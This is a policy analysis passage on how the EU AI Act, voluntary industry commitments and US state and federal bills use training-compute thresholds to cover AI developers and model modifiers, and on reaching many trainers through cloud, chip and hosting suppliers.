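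The 70 to 120 trainers of small base models hardly affect any of these harms, because their general models are much weaker than ones anyone can download. A small model trained on specialized data, such as biology data, could be an exception.

The number of organizations near the frontier may stay small through 2030, but the number able to cause any particular harm will grow. At the rates of improvement in chips and methods described earlier, matching a model that costs $190 million in chip rental to train today would cost about $2.6 million in three years. An agreement among today's frontier developers to withhold a dangerous ability would then have to include many more organizations, or give defenders time to prepare before it fails.

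## Can present safety rules cover many trainers?

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, so it formally covers most organizations that have trained a small base model. Its demanding safety duties start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute and apply to perhaps 15 to 20 developers. California's law starts at 10^26 FLOP and covers at most five.

Neither law requires much of the thousands of organizations that modify other developers' models. Five of the nine developers with the most capable models, including all four Chinese ones, have not signed the code of practice that goes with the EU's AI Act.

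### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and defines them by how many different tasks they can do. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

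The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only a guide. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, but they could cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold and raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its sample were university and non-profit research projects that the law wasn't meant for. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a July 2025 Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

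Anyone who offers such a model in the EU under their own name is its provider, wherever they are based. Every provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere

Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source license don't have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The license must let anyone use the model. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement. The Commission lists that kind of condition among those that disqualify a license, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption.

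Fewer trainers and models exist under the law's definitions than appear in the databases. When several organizations build a model together, usually only the coordinator is the provider. All later versions that a provider makes from one pretraining run are the same model, so Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would count as one. This keeps the number of parties manageable for the regulator.

### The 10^25 threshold

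The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. All of these duties still apply if the provider publishes the weights.

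The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their chip use before a large run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute in advance and report it to two significant figures. A regulator can therefore learn about a large training run months before the model exists. A run that starts below the threshold can cross it later through post-training, so providers have to keep counting the compute they use.

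A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results, but it has to meet the duties while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell just short of the threshold, is an obvious candidate.

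According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. At the $30 billion annualized revenue Anthropic reached in early 2026, its largest possible fine would be about $900 million, roughly the cost of renting chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

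The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions but has moved on to formal questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent those requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

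*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Outsiders can't check these claims well, because estimates from benchmark scores are too rough to show which side of the threshold a model is on when it is close.

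### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right only if the change is significant. Its test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model:

C(modification) > C(original) / 3

The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Estimates for the three companies that have published the most about their training show how the threshold works.

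| Modified model | Compute of the base model | One-third threshold | Modifier's own compute | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer 2 | 5.8×10^24 FLOP | 1.9×10^24 | About 1.7×10^25 | Yes |
| Thomson Reuters' Thomson | Unpublished, perhaps 1.5×10^24 | 5×10^23 | 2×10^22, plus reinforcement learning | Probably not |
| Harvey's Tenet | Unpublished, probably at least 5.8×10^24 | 1.9×10^24 or more | At most about 7×10^23 | Probably not |

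Cursor's figure is based on its own estimate that the Kimi base accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's compute. Cursor's share alone exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so Composer 2 would probably fall under the systemic-risk rules too, even though Kimi K2.5 is below that threshold. The figure for Thomson's base assumes that Alibaba trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2 flagship. The figure for Tenet assumes that Kimi K3 took at least as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and that Harvey's B300 chips trained at the speed of B200s the whole time.

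If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary base model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. Harvey's run lies between the two thresholds, so under this fallback Harvey would, oddly, become a provider if Kimi K3 were an ordinary model but not if it had systemic risk. Harvey could avoid the fallback by making a reasonable estimate of Kimi K3's compute.

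A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and data, unless the base model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier takes on the full safety duties. The Commission accepts that few companies meet the test for becoming a provider today, and expects more to do so as they put more resources into modification.

Sparing developers who modify a model from paperwork is reasonable when they add little to its abilities, but compute is a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous. Laubrock used 2,000 labeled examples to change how models answered. Training a model with 17 billion active parameters on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2×10^17 FLOP, less than one hundred-thousandth of the lower of the Commission's fixed thresholds. Removing a model's safeguards could take a similarly small run.

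For training services, responsibility depends on who modified the model. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service. Amazon keeps the weights of models that customers build on Nova Forge, so it could remain responsible for those models. A company that runs Mistral's tools on its own chips would be responsible for the models it makes.

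### Who has signed

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice, which sets out practical steps for complying with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must prove in some other way that it meets them.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Press reports had counted 26 at the launch in August 2025. The list includes large American companies such as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and small European ones such as Pleias and Dweve. None of the thirteen state-supported trainers appears on it under its own name.

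The Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the code, which is hard to reconcile with the compute data. Of the thirteen developers known to have trained a large base model, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter. Alibaba, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed neither. The Commission may be right if it counts only developers that offer such a model in Europe, since Inflection has stopped training large models and Aramco's customers are mostly elsewhere. But Meta has a large European business. It argued in 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

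Governments have also obtained voluntary promises from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish how they would handle severe risks and to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep the risks below limits they had set. Four more had joined by early 2025. On September 29, 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

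In November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their systems down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the agreement contains no shared limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign.

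The nine developers within a year's progress of the leader in mid-2026 have made very different promises.

| Developer | EU code, September 2026 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
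| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

The Seoul list is the only one that includes both American developers and a leading Chinese one. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, separately committed through an industry alliance to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behavior. American and Chinese developers have therefore accepted some of the same practices, but neither side can check whether the other follows them.

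American companies cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its few members can agree on technical methods quickly, but they do not include the developers whose cooperation is hardest to get.

In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the developers that signed the newest list of safety principles, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The ten principles include keeping humans in control and building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether they bind anyone, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, so signing them may mean little.

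The White House commitment has become more concrete. Its signatories must set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by December 31, and put their internal controls and review committees in place by January 31, 2027. LaCasse reports that no one knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The law probably covers only the five frontier trainers.

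*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. Most of these frameworks protect whistleblowers, and many require incident reports. RAISE sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports, while the deadlines in California and the EU depend on the incident's severity. The frameworks differ more in whom they cover.

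There is no comparable federal law. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

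- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government testers inside AI companies. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

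The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, would set stricter rules for larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who started training a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed outside verifier continuous access to its records.

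The spending test exempts companies like Thomson Reuters, whose whole model programme cost $40 million. It would also exempt a foreign developer that trained a strong model cheaply. The compute test has a similar gap. It would cover Anthropic because of its largest models, but would not require reports on most of the company's 2026 models, which fell below 10^26 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of these models.

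### A fixed threshold or a moving one?

A fixed threshold covers more organizations every year because the same budget buys more compute. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run rises with it, reaching about 7×10^27 FLOP in 2030 if the largest run triples each year. By the forecasts above, about 30 trainers would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP that year, and about six would exceed the moving one.

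Regulators with limited staff may prefer the moving threshold, which keeps the number of covered developers steady and exempts small ones. But the models below it would become more capable each year. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods would make the same compute 64 times as effective after four years. A run just below 7×10^27 FLOP in 2030 would be equivalent to one of about 4.5×10^29 FLOP at 2026 efficiency, or 500 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

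Fixed thresholds have a milder version of the same problem. A 10^25 FLOP training run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 6×10^26 FLOP at 2026 efficiency, two-thirds of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP today.

| Threshold | Level in 2026 (FLOP) | Level in 2030 (FLOP) | Trainers above it in 2030 | Largest exempt run in 2030, at 2026 efficiency |
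|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 10^25 | About 30 | 6×10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 9×10^25 | 7×10^27 | About 6 | 4.5×10^29 |
| Constant ability | 10^25 | 1.6×10^23 | Somewhat under 170 | 10^25 |

These figures extrapolate past efficiency gains, so the last column could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The ranking of the three doesn't depend on the exact rate.

The best choice depends on the harm. A moving threshold is enough for loss of control, which only the leaders can cause. A model that helps someone attack a power grid or make a weapon is still as dangerous after better models exist, although defenders may have had time to prepare. That harm calls for the falling threshold, which would put the heaviest duties on well over a hundred organizations, many of them universities and public institutes.

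Under the AI Act, a developer must always notify the Commission when a training run crosses 10^25 FLOP. The safety duties, however, are meant for models that match "the most advanced", and the Commission says it doesn't tie that phrase to a fixed level of ability. A developer in 2030 could therefore report a run of 2×10^25 FLOP, show that its model was years behind the leaders, and ask to be released from the duties, even though the model might be as capable as the best of 2026. The Commission could refuse, or impose the duties later because of the model's impact, so whether the rules cover such models depends largely on how it uses that discretion.

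It can also change the thresholds. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the regulator raise the compute threshold but did not mention a power to lower it, though the threshold would need to fall if efficiency keeps improving.

Compute is still a useful trigger because a developer knows it before training starts, whereas no one can test a model's abilities until it exists. A sensible rule would require developers above a low compute threshold to run some inexpensive tests, and use the results to decide who takes on the expensive duties. The EU's general tier at 10^23 FLOP already covers most of the organizations that would run such tests, but the EU currently requires only documents from them.

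### Reaching many trainers through a few suppliers

Rules don't have to apply to every trainer directly, because a regulator could also work through the companies that supply many of them.

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents. CSIS notes that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on cloud companies as well as on developers. SB 53 covers only developers. A rule could require cloud companies to report any customer that uses 700,000 H100-hours in a year, which is enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP and costs about $1.9 million. It would cover Arcee's Trinity Large, which needed roughly 900,000 H100-hours, but not a run of 10^23 FLOP, which needs so few chips that it looks like ordinary business use.

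Cloud companies could report each customer's name and total chip-hours without inspecting the work. The reports wouldn't show whether a customer was training a model or running one, but the regulator could ask the customer. They would miss companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, but the owners of large clusters are few and already well known. The reports would also let the AI Office check providers' compute figures, as the open letter asked. The US has taken a step in this direction with its November rule on overseas data centers.

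Chip makers, which are further up the supply chain, can also spot large buyers, since a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips. They know who bought the chips but not what the buyers do with them, and Nvidia can't track chips that smugglers resell or that Huawei makes. Sales records are therefore best for finding large undeclared clusters.

Safety rules reach furthest when they apply to publishers of open weights, because one test before publication covers every later modification. The test has to come before publication because the Commission can withdraw a model but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The developer should also assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and so has to measure what the model can do without them.

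The main publishers are Chinese and have not signed the EU code. The AI Act applies to them if they offer a model in the EU, but fines are hard to collect from a company without European revenue. Hosting companies may be easier to regulate, but when a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the site, as the provider. A rule requiring large hosts to check for the developer's test results would extend oversight to these models without involving the Chinese government. Individuals could still share files privately, but businesses would probably stay with models that reputable hosts carry.

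Training services can enforce a standard on customers' finished models, and both Amazon and Mistral have signed the EU code. But this would let private companies judge their customers, some of which compete with them. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor shows that a supplier may have reasons other than safety for cutting off a customer. A law could limit this risk by setting the tests and letting customers appeal to the regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given developers a similar protection against the government by requiring it to justify an emergency order at a hearing.

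Shared technical standards and outside auditors spread the cost of compliance across developers. A university that trains one model can't afford a safety department like Anthropic's, but it can follow a published test procedure. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills both rely on independent verifiers, so a few licensed firms could examine many developers.

Auditors have an incentive to please the companies that hire them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by having the government license the verifiers and requiring a yearly report to Congress on their independence. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by having government staff do the testing, but that would be hard to extend to a hundred trainers.

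Standards can also be too vague to audit. The Paris Call's signatories promised outside testing without agreeing on what result would be unacceptable, so each can decide for itself whether it passed. An international body could set common limits. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create a body that would monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU supports. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and most of the developers that such a body would need to monitor are American.
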